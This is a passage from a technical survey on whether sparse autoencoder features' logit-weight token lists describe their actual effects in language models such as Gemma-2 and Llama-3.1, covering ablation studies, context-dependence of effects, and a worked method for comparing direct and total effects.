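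Researchers have found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. One use they describe is hedging. When a text begins to repeat itself, the model tends to predict that the repetition will continue, and entropy neurons reduce its confidence in that prediction. The model then does slightly worse when the repetition continues but avoids large errors when it doesn't.

#### SAE features that do the same

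Some SAE features also appear to regulate confidence. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were accidents of training. In the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, they looked for features whose encoder direction lies partly in the span of the ten directions to which the unembedding gives the least weight.

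Only about 0.4% of the features in that SAE, roughly 65 of 16,384, passed the threshold. Three quarters of these were active on more than 10% of tokens. The texts that activate them have no clear theme, and the features typically promote undertrained tokens that make no sense together.

Sun and colleagues removed the information along each of these features' decoder directions. For some features, this changed the entropy of the model's output much more than it did for randomly selected features. Feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. It forms a pair with feature 13748, which points in nearly the opposite direction, and the pair's activation closely follows the output entropy. Removing their direction made the model more confident, but the change was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues found the same evidence of rescaling in neurons.

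A token list is especially unhelpful for features that work through normalisation. A feature page will always show ten tokens, because every direction has ten highest logit weights, even if its direct effect on the logits is tiny. A list of glitch tokens can suggest that a feature works through normalisation, but doesn't prove it. Sun and colleagues found that several of the features they tested had a negligible effect on entropy, and they suspect that some of these track other internal signals.

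### Features for single words

The simplest features are a favourable case for testing whether direct effects survive later layers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". If later layers usually undid features' direct effects, ablating such a feature would have no consistent effect on its word's logit.

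They ran the test in five models, on every layer for which they had an SAE. The SAEs came from GemmaScope and LlamaScope, which are large public collections for the Gemma and Llama models, and from a third family trained by independent researchers, called BatchTopK after the rule that decides which features are active. Cho and colleagues compared each decoder direction with the model's token embeddings and kept the features that matched one token much better than any other. They then ablated each of these features at the positions where it was active and measured the change in the matching token's logit.

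In 178 of 208 layers, this lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating control features with similar activations did.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Layers whose features affected a later layer's reading | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
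| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

The drop in the logit is a total effect, so it is evidence against later layers routinely cancelling or reversing what these features write. Selecting features that align with a token could alone produce some of the effect, especially in the Gemma-2 models, because of their shared matrix. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases when Cho and colleagues used controls with similar alignment.

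A significant drop can be small. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, 38% of those for function words and 13% of those for ordinary nouns. The test may also miss a feature's main role. A feature for "triangle" is active on the word "triangle", and the test measures whether ablating it makes the model less likely to write "triangle" again immediately. The feature may mainly promote the words that tend to follow, as with the feature for "primary" that made Gemma-2 repeat "school".

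#### What the last column measures

The last column shows how often the token's rank stayed within twice its original value when Cho and colleagues ablated the feature and applied the logit lens at the same layer. They call this recovery and attribute it to other features that compensate. But no later layer has run at that point, and the other features in the stream are unchanged. A high value therefore means that the rest of the stream already gave the token about the same rank, which isn't self-repair in McGrath and colleagues' sense. A token that falls from 10,000th to 19,000th place also counts as recovered.

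#### Whether the SAE family makes the difference

Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on its SAE family. Their evidence is good for Gemma-3-1B, where BatchTopK features had a significant effect in twice as many layers as GemmaScope features did. BatchTopK features also had somewhat larger effects across 627 pairs of features for the same token in the two Gemma models that have both families.

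The case for LlamaScope is weaker. No model in the table has both a LlamaScope SAE and one from another family, so the difference could come from the models rather than from how the SAEs were trained. Llama-3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the logit lens at an early layer may not show the word that a feature recognises, whether or not the feature is active. Ablating the feature would then barely change the word's rank, and later readings would also show little effect, which is the pattern in the table.

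Cho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the activation function, which determines which features are active. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of the same size, features from an SAE with JumpReLU, the function GemmaScope uses, had larger effects than features from one with TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK. The comparison between families showed the opposite, so the activation function alone can't explain the differences. An ablation result for a feature in one SAE doesn't necessarily hold for a similar-looking feature in another, even in the same model.

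### How the mismatch varies with depth

In Chinchilla 7B, the mismatch between direct and total effects changes direction with depth. Ablating an early layer has a large total effect but almost no direct effect, so reading tokens from the layer's output misses nearly everything it does. In the middle of the network, the total effect tends to be smaller than the direct effect because of erasure and self-repair. The last layers act almost entirely through the direct path because few layers follow them.

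The features Cho and colleagues studied fit the early and late parts of this pattern. The table shows the average change in the matching token's logit after ablation.

| Model and SAE family | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 |

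In the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B, these features hardly affect the logit of their own token. The largest change in the table, −0.262, lowers a token's odds by only about 23% if the other logits stay the same. Liu and Deng found much larger changes when they ablated features with coherent lists. This is partly because they used the text on which each feature was most active, while Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where the feature was active.

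Ablating features in early layers did change the logit-lens readings of later layers, and the total disruption was 4 to 16 times larger for the first quarter of layers than for the last. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that early features pass information on, while late features shape the output directly. But part of the difference may arise because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has roughly seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, so the total would be much larger even if each later layer changed by the same amount.

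Liu and Deng measured routing only at the next attention layer, so their measurements don't depend on total effects. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating query specialists had its largest median effect, 0.246, at layer 5, the earliest layer they tested. The effect fell to about 0.056 at layers 10 and 15 and to 0.010 at layer 35, then rose to 0.028 at layer 40. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was also largest at the earliest layer tested. The effect of ablating key hubs showed no clear trend across layers in either model.

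The corrected readings also suggest that direct and total effects agree more closely in later layers, since Query Lens improved token lists most at early layers and the Jacobian lens nearly coincides with the logit lens at the end of the model. A direct comparison of the two effects for SAE features is missing. Cho and colleagues' depth figures and Liu and Deng's ablations give only total effects, so they can't show what share of a feature's direct effect survives at each layer.

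Token lists become more accurate in later layers, but they can still miss a feature's effect through rescaling, because the final normalisation comes after every layer. Sun and colleagues found confidence-regulating features in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, where a token list should otherwise be most accurate.

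## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

A list of promoted tokens gives a feature the same ranking of the vocabulary in every text where it is active. Corrected lists do this too, because the Jacobian lens and similar methods average over contexts before ranking the tokens. If a feature promotes "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, no single ranking can describe its effect in both.

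### Activation strength and the odds

A feature's activation varies from text to text, so even its direct effect is not the same everywhere. Suppose a feature has logit weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ on two tokens. Leaving normalisation aside, at activation $z$ the direct path multiplies the odds of A against B by

$$e^{z(w_A-w_B)} = \left(e^{\,w_A-w_B}\right)^z .$$

The logits change in proportion to $z$, but the odds change exponentially. If an activation of 1 triples the odds, an activation of 5 multiplies them by $3^5 = 243$.

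The effect on the probabilities depends on the starting odds. If A and B are the only plausible tokens and the odds of A start at 1 to 1,000, an activation of 1 raises A's probability from 0.1% to 0.3%, and an activation of 5 raises it to about 20%. If A and B start out equally likely, the same activations raise A's probability from 50% to 75% and 99.6%, respectively.

The tokens keep the same order at every activation, so the list doesn't become wrong. But feature pages mostly show the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and a reader who learns the feature from those texts will overestimate its effect on others. At an activation of 0.5, this feature multiplies the odds by only 1.7. The weaker effect may partly explain why weak activations are often harder to interpret.

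This calculation covers only the direct path, since later layers needn't respond in proportion to the activation.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature's effect changes direction between contexts. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), removes the same feature in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the logits. They applied it to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12, about halfway through the model.

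The experiments used three SAEs with 65,536 features each. The first is a standard ReLU SAE. The second is a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations on each input. The third is a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs and is trained with smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

Let $\hat{x}$ be the SAE's reconstruction of the activation in context $c$, and let $F_c$ stand for the rest of the model, up to the logits. The effect of removing feature $j$ is

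$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = F_c(\hat{x} - z_j d_j) - F_c(\hat{x}).$$

Both runs start from the reconstruction, so they differ only in the feature. Comparing the reduced reconstruction with the original activation would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error. But neither run is the model's ordinary computation. Liu and Deng instead subtract the same vector from the original activation, and nonlinear later layers could respond differently to the subtraction in that case.

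The subtracted vector has the same direction in every context. If no layers or normalisation followed, every $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ would be a multiple of the feature's logit weights. FEGA therefore measures how much the context changes how the rest of the model processes the feature. It doesn't compare the effects with the logit weights, so a feature could have a highly consistent effect that its list of promoted tokens doesn't reflect.

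Hoang and colleagues scale each effect to length 1 and compute the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos\!\big(\Delta_j^{(c_i)},\,\Delta_j^{(c_k)}\big).$$

Suppose each effect is the sum of a part common to all contexts and a part unrelated to anything else. Then $C$ is the share of the effect's squared size due to the common part. A feature must have a $C$ of at least 0.80 to count as having one consistent direction. A feature with a $C$ of 0.6 would fail, even though one ranking of tokens could capture more than half of its effect.

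### Five tasks and two kinds of role

Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency of a feature's effect to depend on its role. A value-like feature represents much the same information, such as a stored fact about Paris, wherever it is active. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, and the prompt supplies the content. The terms come from programming, where a variable can hold either a value or a pointer to where the value is stored.

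They chose features using five tasks:

- In Literal Sequence Copying, a random run of words appears early in the prompt, followed by a target word. The run appears again at the end, and the model has to repeat the target.
- In Word Content, each prompt assigns a label to certain trigger words. The model has to give the right label for a list that contains those words among distractors.
- PrOntoQA uses invented words. The examples show that every "storpist" is a "stopin", and the model has to complete the rule for a new name.
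- Token Translation gives a few translated words and asks for another. It combines an operation with stored vocabulary, so Hoang and colleagues treat it as a hybrid.
- RAVEL tests stored facts, such as which country Paris is in.

For each of the first four tasks, they used 50,000 prompts that Gemma answers correctly, built from 1,000 templates or example sets. They kept a feature if it was active at the final token in at least 90% of all prompts and also met that threshold within at least 90% of the templates or example sets. Although Token Translation is a hybrid, they count its features as pointer-like too.

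For RAVEL, a mask was trained to find the value-like features, which are those needed to change a city's country without changing its other attributes.

The table shows how many features they selected and, for the first four tasks, the model's accuracy after they removed the whole set.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 (95.7%) | 5 (65.1%) | 4 (64.3%) |
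| Word Content | 25 (76.5%) | 9 (18.4%) | 14 (19.9%) |
| PrOntoQA | 78 (71.3%) | 22 (47.1%) | 20 (17.9%) |
| Token Translation | 27 (89.9%) | 14 (72.9%) | 16 (66.0%) |
| RAVEL | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |

Accuracy was 100% before the removal. Removing the same number of other features, matched for how often and how strongly they are active, left average accuracy between 92% and 99%. The selected sets matter to the tasks, though this doesn't show that every feature in them does. Some features serve several tasks. In the TopK SAE, four of the five copying features are also among the nine for Word Content.

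### How many features have a consistent effect

FEGA tests each feature for a series of patterns, using up to 64 contexts, and assigns the first one that fits. It tests for a single direction, then for a single axis along which the effect can point either way, and then for a few separate directions. A feature is low-dimensional if its effects, or their deviations from an average effect, lie mostly within a few dimensions. It is diffuse if its effects spread over many dimensions, and undefined if they fit none of the patterns.

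About 45% of the value-like features had too few usable contexts to classify. The table gives the shares among the rest.

| Effect | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| One axis, both signs | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Several separate directions | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
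| Low-dimensional | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

The 239 pointer-like cases count a feature once for every task that selected it.

Almost no feature in either group has one consistent direction. Of the 239 pointer-like cases, 80 fit some pattern, and 74 of those are diffuse. Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse, but the analysis doesn't show what the effects look like in the two thirds of cases that fit no pattern. Low-dimensional effects are much more common among value-like features, which is the main difference between the groups.

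### Why a copying feature's tokens have to change

Suppose a feature is active on every copying prompt, and the right answer is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If the feature always added the same logit weights $w$, it would change the right answer's logit, relative to the other word's, by $w_{\text{apple}} - w_{\text{car}}$ in the first prompt and by $w_{\text{car}} - w_{\text{apple}}$ in the second. These differences are negatives of each other, so a feature that helped in one prompt would hurt equally in the other.

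The same holds for any number of possible answers. If each of $N$ words is equally likely to be the answer, a fixed list favours the right word over the average candidate by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (w_t - \bar{w}) = 0$$

on average. A fixed list can still favour all the candidates over everything else, for example ordinary words over punctuation. It can't pick out the right one.

A feature can promote different tokens in different prompts by acting through attention. For example, it might change a head's query so that the head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence and copies it. The feature writes the same direction in every prompt, but its effect on the output depends on which word the head copies. If that word is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, removing the feature would lower the logit for "apple" in the first and "car" in the second. If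 nothing else changed, the two effects would have a cosine similarity of 0.

If the right answer were different in every prompt, FEGA would find no common direction, even though the feature would always promote the word that followed the run last time. Because FEGA records every effect in terms of fixed tokens, a completely reliable copying feature would produce the same scattered result as an erratic one. Measuring how much each feature changes the logit of the right answer in each prompt would distinguish the two.

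Other work has found signs of pointers in language models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism in which the model stores a reference to part of a story and later uses it to retrieve the word from that part. If so, swapping the stored references should change the model's answer, for example from "coffee" to "beer".

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a pointer that specifies a particular word but retrieves it only if the word is in the prompt. A feature that carried such a pointer could have an accurate token list but no effect in some prompts.

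#### Copying with fixed tokens

Copying can also involve features whose promoted token never changes. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. In the second layer of the small model GELU-2L, they found a feature that is active when the current word appeared earlier in the text, followed by "board". The token it promotes most is "board", and they found hundreds of similar features for other tokens.

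These results are compatible with those of Hoang and colleagues. A pointer-like feature could help a head find the right word, and a feature specific to that word could then represent what the head copied. The token list would accurately describe only the second feature's role.

The 90% rule keeps features that are active whatever the answer is, so it could not have selected a "board" feature, which is active only when the answer is "board". The features it keeps can help the model pick the answer only if their effects vary. Some of the variation among pointer-like features therefore follows from how Hoang and colleagues chose them. Their experiments do show that such features exist and that the model relies on them.

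### How far the result extends

The comparison between the two groups is less well supported than the finding that consistent directions are rare. The mask for RAVEL selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and probably not all of them represent facts about countries. RAVEL also covers many cities. A feature that helps the model look up the country of any city would have to promote different countries for different cities, which makes it pointer-like by Hoang and colleagues' definition.

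The number of contexts also matters. FEGA accepts subspaces of up to eight dimensions, and eight effects can never span more than eight, so eight unrelated effects from eight contexts would count as low-dimensional by the published thresholds. This is unlikely to affect pointer-like features, which are active on nearly every prompt of their task, but many value-like features have few usable contexts and could be labelled low-dimensional for this reason. Hoang and colleagues mark most results from fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory, but still include them in the counts.

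Other choices could make consistent features look scattered. FEGA gives each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens equal weight, however unlikely. A feature that promotes the same few plausible words in every context might therefore look scattered because its effects vary on thousands of tokens the model would never write. Scaling every effect to length 1 gives the weakest effects as much influence as the strongest. In the sample used to check the calculations, the model ran in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. If the main experiment used it too, rounding errors may account for some of the scatter in weak effects.

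#### One layer of one model

Half of Gemma-2-2B's network comes after layer 12, so the context can change a feature's effect in many later layers. Lee and colleagues computed corrected vectors for Gemma-3-1B, and those for layers near the output varied far less between texts, so consistent directions could be much more common in later layers.

Cho and colleagues examined 2,872 features for single words across all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For 88.3% of them, ablation lowered the logit of the matching word on average. So the average effect usually has the expected sign, but the effect in a particular text could still be reversed. The study's results for other models varied with depth and SAE family, so a result from one layer of one model may not hold elsewhere.

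### The same vector, different answers

FEGA only removes features, whereas Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) added them in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They looked for features in the first-generation Gemma 2B that make the model carry out a task without worked examples. One such feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. Adding one of these features improved the model's predictions on prompts for that feature's task, and most of the features helped with exactly one task.

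An antonym feature has to promote "slow" after "fast" and "small" after "big", so no fixed list of tokens can account for that improvement. Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged over prompts, so their result doesn't show that the feature helped on every prompt.

Earlier work found the same with function vectors. Like SAE features, these are directions, but they are computed from worked examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that many of them encode words from the right set of answers. But a different vector that boosted the same words by the same amounts recovered at best a fraction of the function vector's effect. The rest came from components in the middle layers that the function vector activated.

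*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the best layer and strength for each vector, vectors for forming plurals made the models give the right word 85–100% of the time, depending on the model, and vectors for the past tense did so 82–98% of the time. Even vectors that worked more than 90% of the time had token lists that made no sense.

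A fixed vector can change a model's behaviour consistently even when its effect on the logits varies between prompts. For example, a vector that turns each noun into its own plural affects the logits differently in every prompt, but it is still a reliable way to control the model. This evidence weakens Hoang and colleagues' suggestion that fixed vectors may be insufficient for controlling operations such as copying because the effects of pointer-like features vary so much.

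A fixed vector can also shift the behaviour it is meant to control in the direction opposite to the one intended. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, for many behaviours, this happened on almost half of the inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), it happened on 29% to 43% of inputs on average, depending on the prompts used to make the vector. The share for individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

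If only the direct path mattered, adding the same vector would favour the same answer over the other on every input, apart from the effects of normalisation. Reversals this common suggest that later layers often determine which answer the vector favours.

### What each view can answer

If a feature's activation is known, its logit weights can describe its direct effect in any context, but at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature's total effect rarely has one consistent direction. Reading a feature's role directly from its logit weights is more plausible for features close to the output and for those specific to one word, such as the "board" feature.

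A corrected reading can capture the part of a feature's effect that is shared across contexts. For a copying feature, almost none of the effect is shared. If the feature raises the right answer by 3 logits and there are 1,000 equally likely answers, its average effect on each answer is 0.003 logits. The corrected list might show that the feature favours words over punctuation, but the order of the words would depend on which texts happened to be used for averaging. For a feature with low-dimensional effects, several lists might work, but the reader would also need to know which list applies in which contexts.

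Interventions can show what a feature does in each prompt and whether that effect follows a rule. For a copying feature, one could change the word to be copied and check whether ablating the feature makes the new word less likely. If this worked for several words, it would support the rule for similar prompts, but not for ordinary text, where the feature might do something else. Tracing which attention head reads the feature, and what that head copies, gives a better basis for predicting the feature's effect on untested prompts.

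## How to compare the two readings of one feature

One can check whether a feature's logit weights describe its role by predicting its effect from them, measuring its direct and total effects in the same texts, and tracing the source of any difference between those two effects. It makes sense to start with the steps that take less work, because their results often change the claim that the steps requiring more work will test.

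### Write down the prediction

The first step, before reading any text that activates the feature, is to write down which tokens it should promote or suppress, at which position, and what result would count against the label. If the top tokens are "her", "she" and "herself", a useful prediction is that ablating the feature will make "her" less likely relative to "his" wherever the feature is active. This comparison helps rule out a feature that promotes all pronouns.

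The prediction has to come first because, after seeing both, a reader can easily find some connection between ten tokens and a page of texts. An automatic label may not be an independent reading. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) announced a labeling method for Neuronpedia that also uses the top tokens, so a label may agree with the token list only because the method used that list.

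### Look at the whole distribution

Compute the feature's logit weights for the full vocabulary, with the gain of the final normalisation merged in, then subtract their mean and plot them. The plot shows whether the top ten tokens stand apart from the rest, and whether the feature suppresses some tokens more strongly than it promotes any.

Liu and Deng considered 23 ways to summarise such a distribution before settling on their three tests. One of the others, mass concentration, is useful here and is the sum of the $k$ highest weights divided by the sum of all positive weights. Suppose ten tokens have centred weights of 0.6 and 17,000 others have 0.5. The ten account for 0.07% of the positive weight, so a good label would describe what the 17,000 have in common.

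A low value doesn't always mean that the list is wrong. If ten tokens have weights of 3 each and 40,000 others have weights of 0.05 each, the ten clearly stand out but account for only 1.5% of the positive weight. The plot can help in such cases. If it suggests a different label, it is worth keeping both labels and testing them against each other.

### Check when the feature is active, and its sign

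A label such as "female pronouns" also implies something about when the feature is active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (July 2026) tested such claims, mostly in a small synthetic model whose true concepts are known. The model represents 22 concepts well in eight dimensions. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on it and matched each concept to the feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign. He then presented each concept alone 500 times and counted how often the matched feature was active.

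In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched features were never active for their concept, even though the cosine similarities were above 0.999. In both cases, the model represented two concepts as opposite directions on the same axis. The SAE learned one feature for the axis, and because its activations can't be negative, the feature was active for only one of the two concepts. The similarity score was nearly perfect for both because it ignored sign.

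Steering would not have revealed the mistake, because a feature's direction can control the output for a concept that the feature never responds to. Ablating one of these features had no effect on the concept it was never active for. But when Bal forced the feature to a negative value, the output for that concept rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average.

How often this happens is uncertain. Bal writes in his abstract that up to 77% of the features that pass a similarity threshold in a deliberately degraded SAE are inactive. But the 77% is 17 out of all 22 matched pairs, most of which fell below the threshold. When he repeated the experiment with stricter control over randomness, 18 pairs passed and three of those were inactive. In GPT-2 small, he tried 83 concepts with a looser threshold. Seven passed, and one of the seven was inactive, which is compatible with a true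 rate anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. He also checked only the last token of each of eight prompts per concept, so he would have missed a feature that is active earlier in the prompt.

The check is worth making whatever the true rate is, because it needs no interventions. It requires about 50 passages in which the feature should be active and 50 in which it shouldn't, with the feature's activation recorded at every token. The second group shows whether the feature is active on nearly everything. A feature that should promote a word should be active just before the word would appear, so its absence on the word itself isn't a failure. The passages should vary in structure. When Bal added passages that repeated the same eight sentences with different country names, more concepts shared a match and fewer passed the threshold.

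You can check the sign of a feature's direct effect by looking at both ends of its list of tokens, ranked by logit weight. If words for the concept have the lowest weights, the feature directly suppresses them.

### Measure the direct effect in context

Logit weights have no natural scale, so they can't be compared with the effect of an ablation until they are expressed as logits in a real text. Let $z_c$ be the feature's activation in text $c$, $h_c$ the final residual vector at the same position, and $s_c$ the size by which normalisation divides it. With $\tilde{W}_U$ as the unembedding that includes the gain, the direct effect is

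$$D_c = \frac{\tilde{W}_U h_c}{s_c} - \frac{\tilde{W}_U (h_c - z_c d)}{s'_c},$$

where $s'_c$ is the size of $h_c - z_c d$. This takes one run of the model, since the subtraction happens after the last layer.

Recomputing $D_c$ with $s'_c$ set equal to $s_c$ gives $z_c \tilde{W}_U d / s_c$, which is the logit weights multiplied by the single number $z_c / s_c$. For example, if the activation is 40 and the final vector has size 100, a token with a logit weight of 0.5 gains 0.2 logits. Any difference between the two versions of $D_c$ comes from rescaling.

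Gemma-2 models also apply a soft cap that limits how large a logit can get. Hoang and colleagues measure effects before this cap. Comparing direct and total effects requires measuring both before the cap or both after it.

### Ablate the feature in many texts

The texts on a feature page mostly show the feature at its strongest. A better sample might contain 200 texts, with 40 from each of five activation bands, from barely active to the maximum. An estimate of the feature's average effect on ordinary text should weight each band by its share of the feature's activations. If 90% of the activations fall in the weakest band, an unweighted average would give that band only 20% of the weight.

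The comparison should keep the part of each text that follows the feature's position and include logits measured there too, because later positions may attend to the feature.

The model runs with and without the feature should treat the SAE's reconstruction error the same way. The first comparison is between the full reconstruction and the reconstruction minus the feature, and the second adds the original error back to both. If the two comparisons disagree, the result depends on something the SAE failed to capture. The error has to come from the reconstruction before the ablation. Software that recalculates it afterwards will restore the feature, and the ablation will seem to have no effect.

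The total effect $T_c$ is the logits with the feature minus the logits without it. Hoang and colleagues subtract in the other order, so a positive number in their results means the feature lowered the token's logit. Reversing the sign makes their results comparable with logit weights. The direct and total effects should come from the same baseline run.

#### Choosing the controls

An ablation needs controls because removing anything from the residual stream changes the logits a little. Liu and Deng chose control features whose decoder directions matched the tested feature's in length, to within 5%. But the size of what a feature adds to the residual stream is its activation times that length. On the text that activates the tested feature most, a control with the same length and a tenth of the activation adds only a tenth as much. Matching the product, $z_c \lVert d \rVert$, is therefore better.

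Good control features can be scarce. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found a control for only 51 of 100 features, even without requiring similar activations. When no suitable feature is active, a researcher can subtract a random direction of the right length instead, although later layers may respond less to it than to a real feature.

Twenty controls per text are enough for a rough test. If the tested feature were no different from its controls, it would have the largest effect of the 21 about 5% of the time.

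### Split the total effect by path

Every later component may respond to the feature. Let $\Delta_k$ be component $k$'s output with the feature minus its output without it. At the feature's own position,

$$T_c = \frac{1}{s_c}\,\tilde{W}_U\Big(z_c d + \sum_k \Delta_k\Big) + \text{rescaling}.$$

The two ablation runs provide all the data needed to calculate this. The following example uses invented numbers and sets rescaling to zero.

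| Source of the change | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| One attention head | −1.4 | 0 |
| One later feature | 0 | +1.8 |
| Other parts of the later MLPs | −0.3 | 0 |
| Total effect | +0.3 | +1.9 |

A would be at the top of this feature's token list, and B would probably not be on it. The feature multiplies the odds of A against B by about 6.7 through the direct path alone, but in the full model it multiplies the odds of B against A by about 5.

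The table shows which components produced each change, but not what they were responding to. The later MLPs could have lowered A in response to the feature or the head. One can test this by keeping the feature in place while holding the head at the output it has when the feature is missing. A's total effect rises from 0.3 to 1.7 if the MLPs respond to the feature, and to 2.0 if they respond only to the head. For B, the test is to hold the later feature at its value from the ablated run. If the explanation is right, B's total effect falls from 1.9 to 0.1.

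Comparing the head's output in the two runs also shows whether the −1.4 comes from erasure, which happens while the feature is present, or self-repair, which happens only when the feature is missing.

### Measure how well the two effects agree

Four measures compare the direct effect with the total effect. Before using them, subtract the average effect, where each token counts in proportion to its probability $p_c(v)$ in the baseline run:

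$$\tilde{D}_c(t) = D_c(t) - \sum_v p_c(v)\,D_c(v),$$

and likewise for $T_c$. Otherwise, a change that raises every logit equally would look like an effect.

| Measure | Definition | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top tokens | Share of the ten tokens with the largest direct effect that are also among the ten with the largest total effect | Many tokens are nearly tied, or the two effects differ only in size |
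| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the centred direct and total effects | The tokens that matter are a tiny share of those compared |
| Sign agreement | Share of tokens whose two centred effects have the same sign | Most effects are close to zero, or nearly all have the same sign |
| Ratio of direct to total effect | Direct effect divided by total effect, for one token or for the difference between two | The total effect is close to zero, or indirect effects cancel each other |

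Tokens A and B show why centring matters. Their raw direct and total effects are all positive, so sign agreement is perfect, even though the direct effect is larger for A and the total effect is larger for B. If A and B are the only plausible tokens and equally likely, the centred direct effects are +0.95 and −0.95 and the centred total effects are −0.8 and +0.8, so sign agreement drops to zero. Centring doesn't change a rank correlation within one text, because it shifts every token's effect by the same amount, but it matters when one pools tokens from several texts.

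Overlap can be too strict. If a feature promotes 17,000 tokens almost equally, tiny differences decide which ten come first, so two nearly identical effects could have no overlap. Rank correlation can be too lenient, because ten tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 barely influence it. It can be high even when the top of the list is completely wrong. A reasonable compromise is to calculate rank correlation only over the listed tokens and those with a probability of at least 0.1% in either run.

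The rate of sign agreement should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If 90% of the centred direct effects are negative and so are 90% of the centred total effects, the signs will agree for 82% of tokens even if the two are unrelated. The comparison should exclude tokens whose total effects are no larger than those of the controls.

The ratio of direct to total effect is the easiest measure to interpret but the least stable. It is 6.7 for A and about 0.05 for B, but if A's total effect fell from 0.3 to 0.01, its ratio would rise to 200. For the difference between A and B, the direct effect is +1.9 and the total effect is −1.6, so the ratio is −1.2. It is negative because the two effects rank A and B in opposite orders. A ratio of 1 can also be misleading, because one later component may add 1.8 while another subtracts the same amount. It is therefore best to report both effects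 along with the ratio.

All four measures should be calculated separately for each text before averaging, so that opposite effects don't cancel out.

### Trace what activates the feature and what reads it

The split by path shows that a later feature raises B by 1.8, but not what activates that later feature. An attribution graph can help identify the cause. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes an open library that builds such graphs from transcoders.

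By default, the library computes attributions for the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, so it often leaves out the tokens on a feature's list. It can also compute attributions for the difference between two logits, and A minus B would be a better target for checking the list. The displayed graph omits nodes with little influence, so a feature missing from it may still have some effect.

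An SAE feature has no node in these graphs, because the nodes are transcoder features. One can add its links by hand, using the same products of decoder and encoder directions that link one transcoder feature to another. In the invented example, this would show whether the later feature that promotes B takes input directly from the SAE feature, and what else it needs to be active.

To test a feature's effect on attention, one can multiply its decoder direction by each later head's query and key weights, find the heads with the strongest response, and check whether ablating the feature changes where they attend. Liu and Deng did this only for the next attention layer. In Gemma-2, attention layers alternate between a local window and the whole text, and the number of features with specialised attention roles also rises and falls every two layers. One should therefore check at least the next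 two layers.

### Test the explanation on new prompts

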